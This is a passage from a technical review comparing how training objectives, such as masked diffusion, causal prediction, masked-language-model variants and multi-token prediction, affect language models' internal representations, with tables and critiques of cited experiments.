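If a layer hardly changes the vectors, a model might work without it. Goel and colleagues tested this by skipping layers during inference, passing each vector on unchanged. They ranked the layers by similarity and skipped the highest-ranked ones, with no two adjacent. The results below are for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. The first row gives the complete model's accuracy, and the other rows give the share of that accuracy that remained.

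| Layers skipped | LLaDA-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Dream-Base | Dream-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (accuracy) | 79% | 62% | 74% | 80% |
| 2 | 95% | 82% | 101% | 91% |
| 4 | 94% | 42% | 68% | 18% |
| 6 | 94% | 6% | 22% | 4% |

"Base" is the model after pre-training, and "Instruct" is the version trained further to follow instructions. LLaDA kept 94 per cent of its accuracy with six layers skipped, while Qwen kept 42 per cent with four skipped. LLaDA's greater number of layers doesn't explain the gap. Six layers are 18.8 per cent of LLaDA's depth and five are 17.9 per cent of Qwen's, but Qwen kept only 15 per cent of its accuracy with five skipped. The order was similar on a second mathematics benchmark and two programming benchmarks.

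The choice of which layers to skip matters a great deal even for LLaDA. When Goel and colleagues skipped eight layers and allowed adjacent ones, LLaDA kept 40 per cent of its GSM8K score, compared with 94 per cent under their rule. So LLaDA can do without some layers in the plateau one at a time, but this doesn't show that the whole block does nothing.

### Whether the diffusion objective is the cause

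Goel and colleagues attribute the redundancy to diffusion objectives "rather than architecture alone". Their evidence for diffusion training from scratch comes from one model, LLaDA. They acknowledge that they lacked a from-scratch diffusion model of matching scale, and they leave fully controlled comparisons to future work.

Besides the objective, LLaDA differs from Qwen in its attention mask, depth, training data and tokenizer, and it was trained on about an eighth as many tokens. Each of its attention heads also has its own keys and values (the vectors that attention compares and averages), whereas Qwen shares them among groups of heads. The plateau could come from any of these differences, or from a combination. *Large Language Diffusion Models* reports that the 8B model was trained only once.

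Qwen's starting accuracy in the skipping experiment, 62 per cent, is oddly low, since Nie and colleagues list 91.6 per cent for the same instruction-tuned model on the same benchmark. The two papers' figures are much closer for LLaDA (79 against 77.5) and Dream (80 against 81.0). Something in the prompts, sampling or answer extraction seems to have lowered Qwen's score. This probably doesn't explain the fall to 6 per cent, but it means that Qwen was already performing below its usual level before any skipping.

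Later training can also change how well a model tolerates skipping. With four layers skipped, Dream-Base kept 68 per cent of its GSM8K score and Dream-Instruct kept 18 per cent. This 50-point gap between two versions of one model is about as large as the gap between LLaDA and Qwen. Goel and colleagues place Dream between LLaDA and Qwen. That is true of Dream-Base, but LLaDA and Qwen were both instruction-tuned, and Dream-Instruct did worse than Qwen. Some of the variation is clearly noise, since Dream-Base kept 48 per cent of its score on one programming benchmark with two layers skipped and 91 per cent with three.

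Conzelmann and colleagues compared LLaDA with a closer match, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a causal model with a nearly identical architecture. They measured the similarity between all pairs of layers. LLaDA's early layers were again almost the same as one another, in places across more than 15 layers, while Llama's were not. This makes it less likely that the contrast is peculiar to Qwen or results from the difference in depth.

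Conzelmann and colleagues also found that much of the similarity comes from one of the 4,096 numbers in LLaDA's vectors. This number is very large at every position through the first half of the model, up to five times the next largest, and a number that large can dominate the cosine. For example, suppose one number in a vector is 10 and all the others together have length 3. If the next layer kept the 10 and replaced the rest with something perpendicular of the same length, the cosine would still be 0.92. When they left the large number out, the similarity fell, although LLaDA's layers remained more alike than Llama's. The plateau that Goel and colleagues measured is therefore partly due to this one number, and a probe might well find that the other 4,095 change from layer to layer.

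The same number may also explain why Goel and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens within a layer have very similar vectors in LLaDA's early layers, but not in Qwen or Dream. They interpret this as a sign that LLaDA forms "global" representations, which draw on the whole text rather than mainly on recent tokens. But a large number shared by all positions raises the cosine between any two tokens, whatever text they draw on. LLaDA does depend on the number. When Conzelmann and colleagues removed it, accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems fell from 83 per cent to zero, whereas removing the largest one in Llama lowered accuracy by 4 points.

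To isolate the effect of the training objective, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models on the same data in the same order, one with causal language modeling (CLM) and one with masked diffusion. The average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 for the diffusion model and 0.818 for the causal model. Among the last four layers, it was 0.787 for the diffusion model and 0.829 for the causal model. These differences are in the same direction as those between the large models, but much smaller. The dominant number did not appear, though they had not expected it at this size. They say that only the training objective varied, but their appendix also lists a switch to bidirectional attention for the diffusion model. The comparison therefore supports a combined effect of the objective and the attention mask.

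Other released models could narrow the question further. *LLaDA-MoE* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained from scratch on about 20 trillion tokens, with only one billion of its seven billion parameters active at a time. Nie and colleagues' iLLaDA has the same objective, mask and depth as LLaDA, but it was trained on 12 trillion tokens and shares keys and values among heads, as Qwen does. If iLLaDA also has the plateau, neither LLaDA's smaller amount of training data nor its older form of attention can be necessary for it. Goel and colleagues measured neither model. The original LLaDA project's two one-billion-parameter models, one diffusion and one causal, would allow an even closer comparison because they shared their architecture and data.

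### What Dream's ancestry adds

Dream is the most informative of the three models because its developers started from Qwen's weights, so the two share an architecture, a tokenizer and most of their training history. Dream's developers then trained it on 0.6 trillion tokens of different data, with a new objective and a new mask. If that training had produced a plateau like LLaDA's, the evidence that the objective causes the plateau would have been much stronger, because the only other serious explanations would have been the mask and the additional data.

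Dream did not develop the plateau. Its similarity profile stayed close to Qwen's, and Conzelmann and colleagues found the same with their own measure. This refutes the simplest version of the claim, that any model trained by masked diffusion develops the plateau. Goel and colleagues conclude that the starting weights have a lasting effect. The evidence fits that conclusion, but it also fits the possibility that something peculiar to LLaDA produced the plateau and the objective had little to do with it. The diffusion stage also added only about 3 per cent to the tokens Qwen had already been trained on, so Dream's results don't show what a longer stage would have done.

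Independent evidence suggests that Dream's weights stayed near Qwen's. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) added a scaled copy of the weight changes from Qwen's instruction training to Dream. This raised Dream's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 63.0 to as much as 77.1. Rescaling the changes from Dream's own instruction training raised it no higher than 63.4. Changes computed for one network would hardly help another unless the two still used their weights in much the same way.

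Two models with similar profiles can still compute their answers differently. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, estimated which connections between components most influenced an answer, kept the top 1,000 in each model, and calculated the average layer of that influence. On Countdown, a task where the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, the average fell from layer 16.5 in Qwen to layer 4.8 in Dream, and the two sets of connections barely overlapped. On a task that the model can solve from the preceding text alone, choosing the right name to finish a sentence, the average stayed in the upper half of the layers (17.5 in Qwen and 20.4 in Dream) and the overlap was larger. Kong and colleagues found the same contrast between tasks when they compared LLaMA-2 with DiffuLLaMA,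 a diffusion model made from it.

Diffusion training changed Dream in a way that barely affects the cosine similarity between layers. Cosine similarity measures how much a layer rotates the vectors, and even a small rotation can determine the answer. Kong and colleagues do not attribute the change to the diffusion objective alone, because the data, the decoding method and the course of training also changed.

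Goel and colleagues also suggest that internal similarity to a causal model explains why some diffusion models generate text in a causal-looking order. If so, Dream should work from left to right more than LLaDA does. But *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that LLaDA fills in its text mostly from left to right, with small reversals of one or two tokens, while Dream is more flexible. The paper attributes the difference partly to the training data but mainly to the rule for choosing which token to fill in next, which is not part of the pre-trained model.

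### How much models with the same objective differ

The contrast between LLaDA and Qwen is less informative because causal models also differ from one another. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 causal models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*

Their main method was causal tracing. The researchers give the model the beginning of a factual statement that it completes correctly, then add noise to the vectors of the subject, so that the model becomes less likely to name the right object. Next they restore the output of one attention or MLP module, at one layer, to its clean value. The more the probability of the right answer recovers, the more that module contributes:

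indirect effect = p(correct answer, one module restored) − p(correct answer, nothing restored).

In GPT and LLaMA models, MLPs in the early layers had the largest effects at the last token of the subject, as earlier work on GPT had found. In Qwen models, attention in the early layers contributed heavily. The DeepSeek models in the study were Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek had trained further to imitate its own larger model. They mostly kept the pattern of their original family, much as Dream kept Qwen's similarity profile.

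The division between families isn't clean. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and it mattered in LLaMA-3.2-3B when Choe and colleagues switched off modules. The results varied by method, too. In a small Qwen model, removing the most important attention layer from the restored computation reduced the effect by only 8 per cent, while removing the corresponding MLP reduced it by 84 per cent. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. When they switched off five layers at a time, early attention in Qwen did matter.

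They then looked for the design feature responsible, but MLP width, the number of attention heads and vocabulary size didn't match the pattern. Sharing keys and values among heads didn't explain it either, because both the LLaMA and the Qwen models do it. They conclude that no single factor accounts for the difference. This conclusion has the same weakness as Lialin and colleagues', because with so few families, a factor can matter without matching the pattern across seven models. But the basic finding holds that models can have large internal differences even when they share both objective and mask. A difference between one diffusion model and one causal model may therefore only reflect a difference between two families. Qwen, the only causal family that Goel and colleagues used, is also the unusual one in this study.

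Careful test design can remove a few of the confounds. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) compared LLaDA, LLaDA-MoE, Dream, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 only on questions whose answer is a single token in every model's vocabulary. Otherwise, the number of blanks in the prompt would have given the diffusion models a hint about the answer. This makes the scores comparable, though the tokenizers had already shaped what each model learned.

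Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, examined the tokenizer's role more directly, with an output test that uses no sentences. Each input was a single token given twice. When a model predicted a different token next, Vera Zúñiga recorded that prediction, covering thousands of tokens in 19 models with seven groups of tokenizers. Two models counted as similar if they often gave the same answer for the same token. For ten of twelve models, the most similar other model belonged to the same family, against a chance rate of about 14 per cent. Sharing a family raised agreement by 0.20 on average, and sharing a tokenizer raised it by 0.12.

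Family thus predicts agreement better than tokenizer does, but Vera Zúñiga states that the two remain confounded. Seven groups among 19 models are too few to conclude that the tokenizer contributes nothing. Models from one family also share an architecture, a training schedule and many settings, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these. The models with recurrent states, Mamba and RWKV, resembled one another more than they resembled transformers. This may reflect architecture, but four models from two families are too few to establish this, and the one hybrid of Mamba and attention that could have tested the idea failed to load.

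One pair in the study comes close to an experiment, because Pythia's developers trained two versions of Pythia-410M that were intended to differ only in their data. The second version used the same collection of text with duplicates removed. The two gave the same answer for 64 per cent of the tokens, while Pythia and the similar-sized Mamba agreed on 35 per cent. But Vera Zúñiga found that running the same weights at a lower numerical precision left only 71 per cent of the answers unchanged, so rounding alone had nearly as large an effect as the change in data.

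## Experiments that change only the prediction task

A more direct way to isolate the effect of a training task is to train one network several times on the same text, changing only what it has to predict. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, did this with BERT in three sizes. They expected tasks that seem unrelated to language to produce models that knew less about grammar and meaning, but they reported only small differences. Like the earlier experiment by Voita and colleagues, this one now matters mainly for its design.

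### Five tasks for one network

The base, medium and small networks had 12, 8 and 4 layers, respectively. All learned from the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and English Wikipedia articles. The base models trained for 500,000 steps with 32 sequences per step and the others for 250,000 steps with 64, so every model processed 16 million sequences.

In four of the tasks, the model receives a text with some tokens hidden, such as "flooded" in "The bank flooded last night".

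| Task | What the model has to predict | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| MLM | the hidden word | flooded |
| First character | its first character, out of 29 classes | f |
| Character codes | the sum of its character codes, modulo 5 | 3 |
| Random labels | an arbitrary number from 0 to 4 | any |
| Word detection | which words are out of place | no hidden word |

The character codes are ASCII numbers. Those in "flooded" add up to 733, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. For word detection, 10 per cent of the tokens are replaced with others from the same sequence and another 10 per cent with random vocabulary items, and the model has to find the changes.

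Alajrami and Aletras call MLM and word detection linguistically motivated and the other three tasks not, because a person could hardly guess how the text relates to the answer. But the hidden word determines both its first character and its code sum. To predict either one well, a model has to estimate which words fit the context and add up their probabilities:

p(label c | context) = Σ p(v | context), summed over all words v with label c.

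For example, the character codes in "is" sum to 220 and those in "are" sum to 312, so their labels are 0 and 2. Representing the subject as plural helps a model choose between these labels after "The keys". This makes it less surprising that the character-code model scored highest of all on a probe for the subject's number, and it means that only the random labels can be unrelated to the text.

### How small the differences are

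After pre-training, Alajrami and Aletras trained a small nonlinear probe for each of nine properties, using 100,000 sentences per property. Each probe received the vector of BERT's special sentence token, and they reported accuracy at each model's best layer. The table shows results for the base models, with the average across the nine probes in the last row. The figures for the untrained control, a network of the same design with random weights, come from Jawahar and colleagues, who had published them three years earlier.

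| Probe | Untrained | MLM | Word detection | First character | Character codes | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 92.5 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 95.0 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 29.8 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 39.6 |
| Top constituents | 55.2 | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 50.1 | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 63.8 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
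| Number of the subject | 67.4 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 |
| Number of the object | 63.7 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 70.3 |
| A noun or verb replaced | 50.6 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| Two clauses in reverse order | 50.3 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 63.3 |
| Average | 58.2 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 67.3 |

Excluding random labels, the tasks are within two points of each other on average, so the headline describes the averages well, but it fits some individual probes much less well. On the probe for detecting a replaced noun or verb, MLM gained 11.1 points over the untrained network, while the character-code task gained only 3.4. That makes sense, because MLM is the only task that requires predicting the exact word. The sentence-length probe hardly separates the tasks, since a network with random weights already reaches 92.5 per cent.

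Alajrami and Aletras illustrate their conclusion with results on top constituents (the largest phrases in the parse tree), but the figures in their text don't match their tables. In the text, they give MLM's score as 83.6 per cent and compare it with 81.4 for character codes. In the tables, 83.6 is the score for word detection and MLM has 76.9, so the character-code model beat MLM by 4.5 points. This supports their view that a useful task need not look linguistic, but not the claim that tasks hardly differ, because word detection and MLM, the two linguistically motivated tasks, are 6.7 points apart.

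Reporting only the best layer's accuracy also hides how deep that layer is. For tense, clause order, and the grammatical number of the subject and object, the word-detection model did best at layer 5 or 6 and the MLM model at layer 10 or 11. At layer 5, accuracy on swapped words was 80.7 per cent for word detection and 59.8 per cent for MLM. This 20.9-point gap is more than four times the gap between their best layers.

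The models differed more after fine-tuning than on the probes. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the base models trained on MLM and word detection both averaged 79.8, compared with 76.7 for the model trained on first characters and 75.2 for the one trained on character codes. The character-code model was 4.6 points behind the MLM model after fine-tuning, but only 0.3 points behind on average across the probes.

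Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the data and model size may matter more than the objective. They didn't vary the data, so their experiment can't test the claim about data. Going from the small to the base model raised MLM's average probe score by about three points, not much more than the two-point spread among the four tasks.

### Random labels and the learning rate

Averaged over the nine probes, MLM's lead over random labels was 9.2 points at base size, 1.9 at medium and 1.5 at small. On tense, the base model scored 72.1 per cent with random labels and 88.5 with MLM. The small model scored 85.5 and 86.4, and at medium size random labels were slightly ahead. This suggests that the task itself did not cause the large gap at base size, because the smaller networks should then have shown a similar one.

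The most likely explanation is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At base size, Alajrami and Aletras used 0.0001 for MLM and a twentieth of that, 0.000005, for random labels. At the two smaller sizes, they used 0.0001 for both tasks. The base model with random labels probably stayed much closer to its starting weights, and its average score is halfway between those of the untrained network and the MLM model. It also averaged only 56.4 on GLUE, while the small random-label model, with a third of the layers, averaged 68.1. Training a base model on MLM at the lower rate would have tested this explanation. The other three base models were trained at half of MLM's learning rate, so none of the base-size comparisons with MLM changed only the task.

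The smaller random-label models did surprisingly well. The medium model reached 74.2 per cent on swapped words, where guessing gives 50. This is hard to explain if the procedure draws a new label every time, because the best possible prediction is then a probability of 0.2 for each number, whatever the text, and learning about language wouldn't improve it. If each vocabulary item keeps its arbitrary label, the result is unsurprising, because the task is another version of the character-code task. Alajrami and Aletras don't say which procedure they used. They also don't include untrained models of these sizes as a control, which would show how accurate a shallow network with random weights already is.

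### When the probe resembles the training task

Word detection did best on the swapped-word probe at all three sizes, beating MLM by 4.8, 3.8 and 3.8 points. But its pre-training task was to detect misplaced words, and the probe task is almost the same, except that the swapped words are adjacent and each sentence gets a single label. The score shows that the model learned its pre-training task and that the sentence token's representation contains the result. It is weak evidence that models learn more about syntax in general from word detection.

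Overlap doesn't explain all of the results. The word-detection model had an even larger lead over MLM on top constituents, which it wasn't directly trained to identify. MLM was slightly better at detecting replaced nouns and verbs, even though the word-detection model had been trained to find replaced words. The probe always replaces a noun or verb with another noun or verb, while the random words used in word-detection training often break the grammar as well, so that training may have allowed an easier strategy.

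In any comparison of objectives, a probe can favour one model because the property it tests is close to what that model had to predict. Researchers can reduce this risk by including properties that none of the training tasks target and checking whether the ranking of the models holds across them. In this experiment the ranking did not hold, because each of the four tasks other than random labels came first on at least one probe.

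### A sentence token without a training task

BERT's original next-sentence task used the sentence token, but Alajrami and Aletras removed that task. In the four tasks with hidden tokens, the loss depends only on the predictions at the hidden positions, so training never directly requires the sentence token to summarize anything. Its vector still picks up information, because it passes through the same layers as the other tokens' vectors and can be used in computing them. After the last layer, it is no longer used to compute other vectors, so its final value doesn't affect the loss.

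The layer-by-layer results are consistent with this. In the base MLM model, accuracy on sentence length fell from 96.0 per cent at layer 2 to 73.9 at layer 12. In the first-character model, the swapped-word probe stayed at chance through layer 6, then rose to 85.0 per cent by layer 11. The lower layers may not have encoded the swap, or they may have encoded it in the words' own vectors, which the probe never received. A difference between two tasks could therefore come from how much information reaches the sentence token. The original BERT reached 78.7 per cent on clause order, 13 points above the MLM model here, but it had trained for much longer.

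Alajrami and Aletras report standard deviations over three runs, mostly below one point, but don't say whether they repeated the pre-training or only the probe. They probably repeated only the probe, because some of the deviations are 0.0 even for scores well above chance, which would be very unlikely with three separately pre-trained networks. If so, the deviations have the same limits as those of Li and colleagues.

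### Predicting one token or several

More recent experiments keep the causal mask and change how far ahead the model has to predict. In multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek used for its DeepSeek-V3 model, the loss covers the next k tokens:

L = − Σₜ Σₘ log p(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), with m running from 1 to k.

With k = 2, the model predicts the next two words, so from "The bank" it predicts both "flooded" and "last". Setting k = 1 gives ordinary next-token prediction. Small additional output networks make the extra predictions. Researchers usually discard these networks after training, so models trained with k = 1 and k = 2 both generate one token at a time.

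There is a theoretical reason to expect different prediction tasks to produce different representations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief state" for a vector from which one can predict the whole future of a text as accurately as from all the text so far. Perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that the last vector is a belief state, because the model can look up earlier tokens again and so doesn't have to collect everything in one place.

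In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tested whether multi-token training makes a model plan further ahead. They trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on sentences from an artificial grammar and on path-finding problems. Each problem lists the connections in a small network of numbered nodes, and the model must find a path from node 1 to node 2. The multi-token models predicted four tokens ahead for the grammar and two for the paths.

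To measure planning, they compressed all of a model's vectors for the prompt, except those in the last layer, into one of 256 codes. They compressed the last-layer vector at each later position into one of 64 codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes, as Voita and colleagues had done with clusters of vectors. If the prompt's code reduces uncertainty about the code several steps later, the model's computation on the prompt contained information relevant to that later step.

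For the grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, and slightly more slowly with multi-token training. For the short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first under both objectives, which would fit working backwards from the goal. Every problem had two correct paths and at least one decoy that led nowhere. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the information about the correct path the model had not chosen by the information about a decoy. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model had considered the alternative.

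| Paths | Training | Unchosen path relative to decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | two tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | two tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the two objectives show no consistent differences. The ratios support this, since the ranking reverses between short and long paths. In both cases, the model that solved more problems had the higher ratio, so the ratio may depend on how well a model learned the task rather than on its objective. They calculated each ratio only on the problems that the model had solved. For long paths, that was 60 per cent of the problems for one model and 85 per cent for the other, and the smaller set is probably easier.

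The measure could also have missed real differences. For the short paths, it reduces about 590,000 numbers to a single code, and the reconstruction error is 75 per cent of the size of the original. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also divided each set of values by its maximum. If they did this separately for each model, a method that doubled the information at every position would leave the curve unchanged. They list natural text among their comparisons of the two objectives, but trained their natural-text model only on next-token prediction.

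They preferred this measure to probes because a probe's error depends on how hard the target is to predict. For example, a target that is always zero can be predicted perfectly from vectors that contain no information about it. This is a good reason not to compare a probe for the next token with a probe for the tenth. It matters much less in a comparison of objectives, where researchers must give both models the same probe and target.

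### Experiments that found a difference

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, did find a clear difference. They trained six-layer models to navigate networks of 100 nodes, then compared final-layer vectors from pairs of situations with different next tokens but the same token k steps ahead. They used cosine similarity to measure how much more alike the vectors in these pairs were than those in random pairs. The results for random networks were as follows.

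| Tokens predicted in training | Same token 2 steps ahead | 3 steps ahead | 4 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.171 |

The similarity jumps as soon as training includes the distance that the researchers measured. This is the overlap problem again, because if two situations must lead to the same prediction two steps ahead, through the same output network, training directly pushes their vectors to be alike. The table shows that the objective changed the representation, but not that the models understood the network better in general. Zhong and colleagues also found a drawback. In a tiny linear model trained on the routes A→C→E and B→D→E, two-token training strengthened a connection from A to D that never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E.

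In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some models learned the task only when they were trained to predict more than one token. In one problem, two paths leave a starting node and only one reaches the goal. Next-token models stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, while models trained to predict two tokens reached 100 per cent with half a million examples. On 3-SAT, a logic problem that requires finding values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with next-token training to 87.5 per cent with seven tokens. On the arithmetic game Countdown, it rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent.

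Huang and colleagues traced the path-finding result to attention in a simplified two-layer model. After two-token training, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the node leading to it. They proved that weights for this strategy exist under either objective, but that next-token training from their chosen starting point pushes the first layer away from it. The simplified model computes the extra prediction directly from the first layer's output, so the training signal from that prediction bypasses the second layer. Their full-size models compute every prediction from the final vector, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them, although they found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer model.

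These results are compatible with those of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. On the short paths, both objectives produced models that solved most problems, and the internal measures were similar. Where next-token training fails, the comparison is between a network that has learned the task and one that has not, so we should expect a large internal difference.

### How much each task teaches per token

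The five BERT models of each size shared their text, tokenizer, number of layers and attention mask, so none of these can explain why word detection and MLM led to different scores. No comparison of released models could rule out all four. The remaining possible explanations are the task, the training settings that changed with it, and chance.

Models trained on the same text can still receive different amounts of information from their prediction tasks. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the identity of a hidden word provides at most log₂ 30,000 = 14.9 bits. Its first character provides at most 4.9 bits and its code sum 2.3. If the procedure hides 15 per cent of the tokens, 100 tokens of text provide at most 223 bits from word identities, 73 from first characters or 35 from code sums. For word detection, the limit is about 72 bits if the model judges every token as changed or unchanged and a fifth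 of them have changed. The actual amounts are lower because many answers are easy to guess. The limits also don't predict the probe scores. Word detection had the highest average score, although its limit is about a third of the limit for identifying hidden words.

After a fixed number of steps, a model trained on one task may therefore have nearly finished improving while a model trained on another is only partway through. Alajrami and Aletras report a GLUE average of 82.1 for a BERT trained for 40 passes over its data, and 79.8 for their own MLM model. That BERT was also trained on the next-sentence task, but the gap suggests that their models could still improve, and the differences between tasks might have grown or shrunk with more training. To find out, researchers would have to probe each model at several points during training.

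The prediction task can also affect which facts a model learns from the same text. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, considered training data with paths from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C. Earlier work had found that next-token models often fail to infer that C is reachable from A. In a simplified one-layer model, the loss on the second predicted token strengthens this missing link, but it also creates some false connections. Teoh and colleagues go further and train the model to predict its own next vector, which determines probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just the correct token.

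None of these experiments compares CLM with MLM. The BERT models all used bidirectional attention, and the multi-token models all used causal attention. Switching between CLM and MLM normally means changing the attention mask as well.

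## Encoders and decoders trained on the same recipe

Researchers compare MLM with CLM, holding almost everything else fixed, by training an encoder and a decoder as a pair. Both networks have the same tokenizer, number of layers and vector size, and learn from the same texts on the same learning-rate schedule. The encoder learns by MLM and the decoder by CLM, each with its usual attention mask, so comparing the two measures the combined effect of mask and objective.

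A large collection of results is hard to interpret without pairs of encoders and decoders trained on the same recipe. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, pooled 134 published scores on BLiMP, a test in which a model should find a grammatical sentence more probable than a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. Causal models scored about 9 points lower than bidirectional ones. The analysis controlled for the amount of training data, but not for the number of parameters or the kind of text. All the models in the review above a billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens were causal.

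Most results from paired models are scores after fine-tuning, which are only indirect evidence about representations. A few experiments probed frozen vectors, and their results look rather different.

### Ettin's six pairs

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) describes Ettin, the largest set of pairs, with models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper's text mentions five pairs, but its tables give results for an encoder and a decoder at six sizes. Most of the models trained on about 2 trillion tokens: 1.7 trillion of mixed text, 250 billion with longer documents, and 50 billion while the learning rate fell almost to zero. The billion-parameter pair trained on only a third as many tokens because the researchers ran short of computing time.

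A shared recipe can still favour one side, since the best learning rate for MLM may not be the best for CLM. Ettin's recipe came from an encoder, ModernBERT, so it might suit encoders better. Weller and colleagues checked this by comparing their models with others of similar size. Their 150-million-parameter encoder averaged 88.9 on GLUE, against 88.4 for ModernBERT. Their largest decoder averaged 59.0 on ten generative tasks, against 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. So the recipe did not badly handicap either side, although one may have been closer to its best than the other.

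The table shows three measures. In MNLI, a model predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The retrieval score is higher when passages that answer a search query appear near the top of the results. The last two columns give averages over the ten generative tasks.

| Parameters | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Retrieval, encoder | Retrieval, decoder | Generative, encoder | Generative, decoder |
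|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

On MNLI, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2, while the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 88.2. The 68- and 400-million-parameter encoders also beat the next larger decoders, but the two smallest encoders did not. Each MNLI score is the best of 160 combinations of fine-tuning settings, and Weller and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. The consistency across sizes is more convincing than any single gap, because if the two types were equally good, the encoder would win all six comparisons on a task only one time in 64.

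Decoders have the higher generative average at every size, and their lead grows from 1.3 to 8.3 points. Part of that lead may come from how the encoders had to answer. Weller and colleagues put three mask symbols after the prompt, had the encoder fill in the first, and repeated this until the answer was complete. They say the method could be improved, and they had to adjust it for two of the ten tasks.

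Encoders did better on some of these tasks. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the smallest encoder led by 7.0 points and the 400-million-parameter one by 2.0 (35.6 against 33.6). At a billion parameters, the decoder led by 2.4 (39.7 against 37.3). OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, shows the same pattern. Size alone may not explain the reversal, since the largest pair also trained on less text.

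Weller and colleagues name SciQ as a further exception, but this is probably a mistake. In the table comparing all the models, the decoders' scores for SciQ and Social IQA appear to be swapped. Their separate table for decoders gives the 400-million-parameter model 91.8 on SciQ and 45.5 on Social IQA, while the larger table reverses these numbers. With the scores corrected, the decoder leads on SciQ by 26 points, and the "huge gains" the text reports for decoders on Social IQA shrink to 1.6 points at this size.

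Weller and colleagues also used the pairs to study gender bias, with sentences about people in various occupations. Both types chose male pronouns most often, but encoders chose neutral ones more often than decoders did. Weller and colleagues attribute this difference to the MLM objective, but the attention mask and the scoring also differed. The encoders filled in a hidden pronoun, while the decoders' choice was the version of the sentence they gave the highest probability. In tests by Lialin and colleagues, changing the scoring method was enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

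On the harder task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 70.3 per cent and the decoder 55.3 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The three smallest pairs scored close to guessing, so they provide little evidence about how encoders and decoders differ.

Weller and colleagues also released 236 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) for each model. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) used some of them to follow how models learn the meaning of phrases such as "let alone" and "much less". Early in training, a 400-million-parameter encoder and a billion-parameter decoder both improved on plausible sentences but did not improve as much on implausible ones. This suggests that both relied partly on general knowledge of what is likely. The two models belong to different pairs, so the comparison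 between them isn't controlled.

### A smaller budget and more variations

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models on up to about 150 billion tokens each, varying the masking rate and the order of the objectives, and did more than 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs. Their basic comparison covers three model sizes, each trained on 100 billion tokens of English web text. The table gives averages over three datasets per task and five fine-tuning seeds, with MLM at a masking rate of 40 per cent.

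| Task | 210M, MLM | 210M, CLM | 610M, MLM | 610M, CLM | 1B, MLM | 1B, CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 84.9 | 82.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Token classification | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
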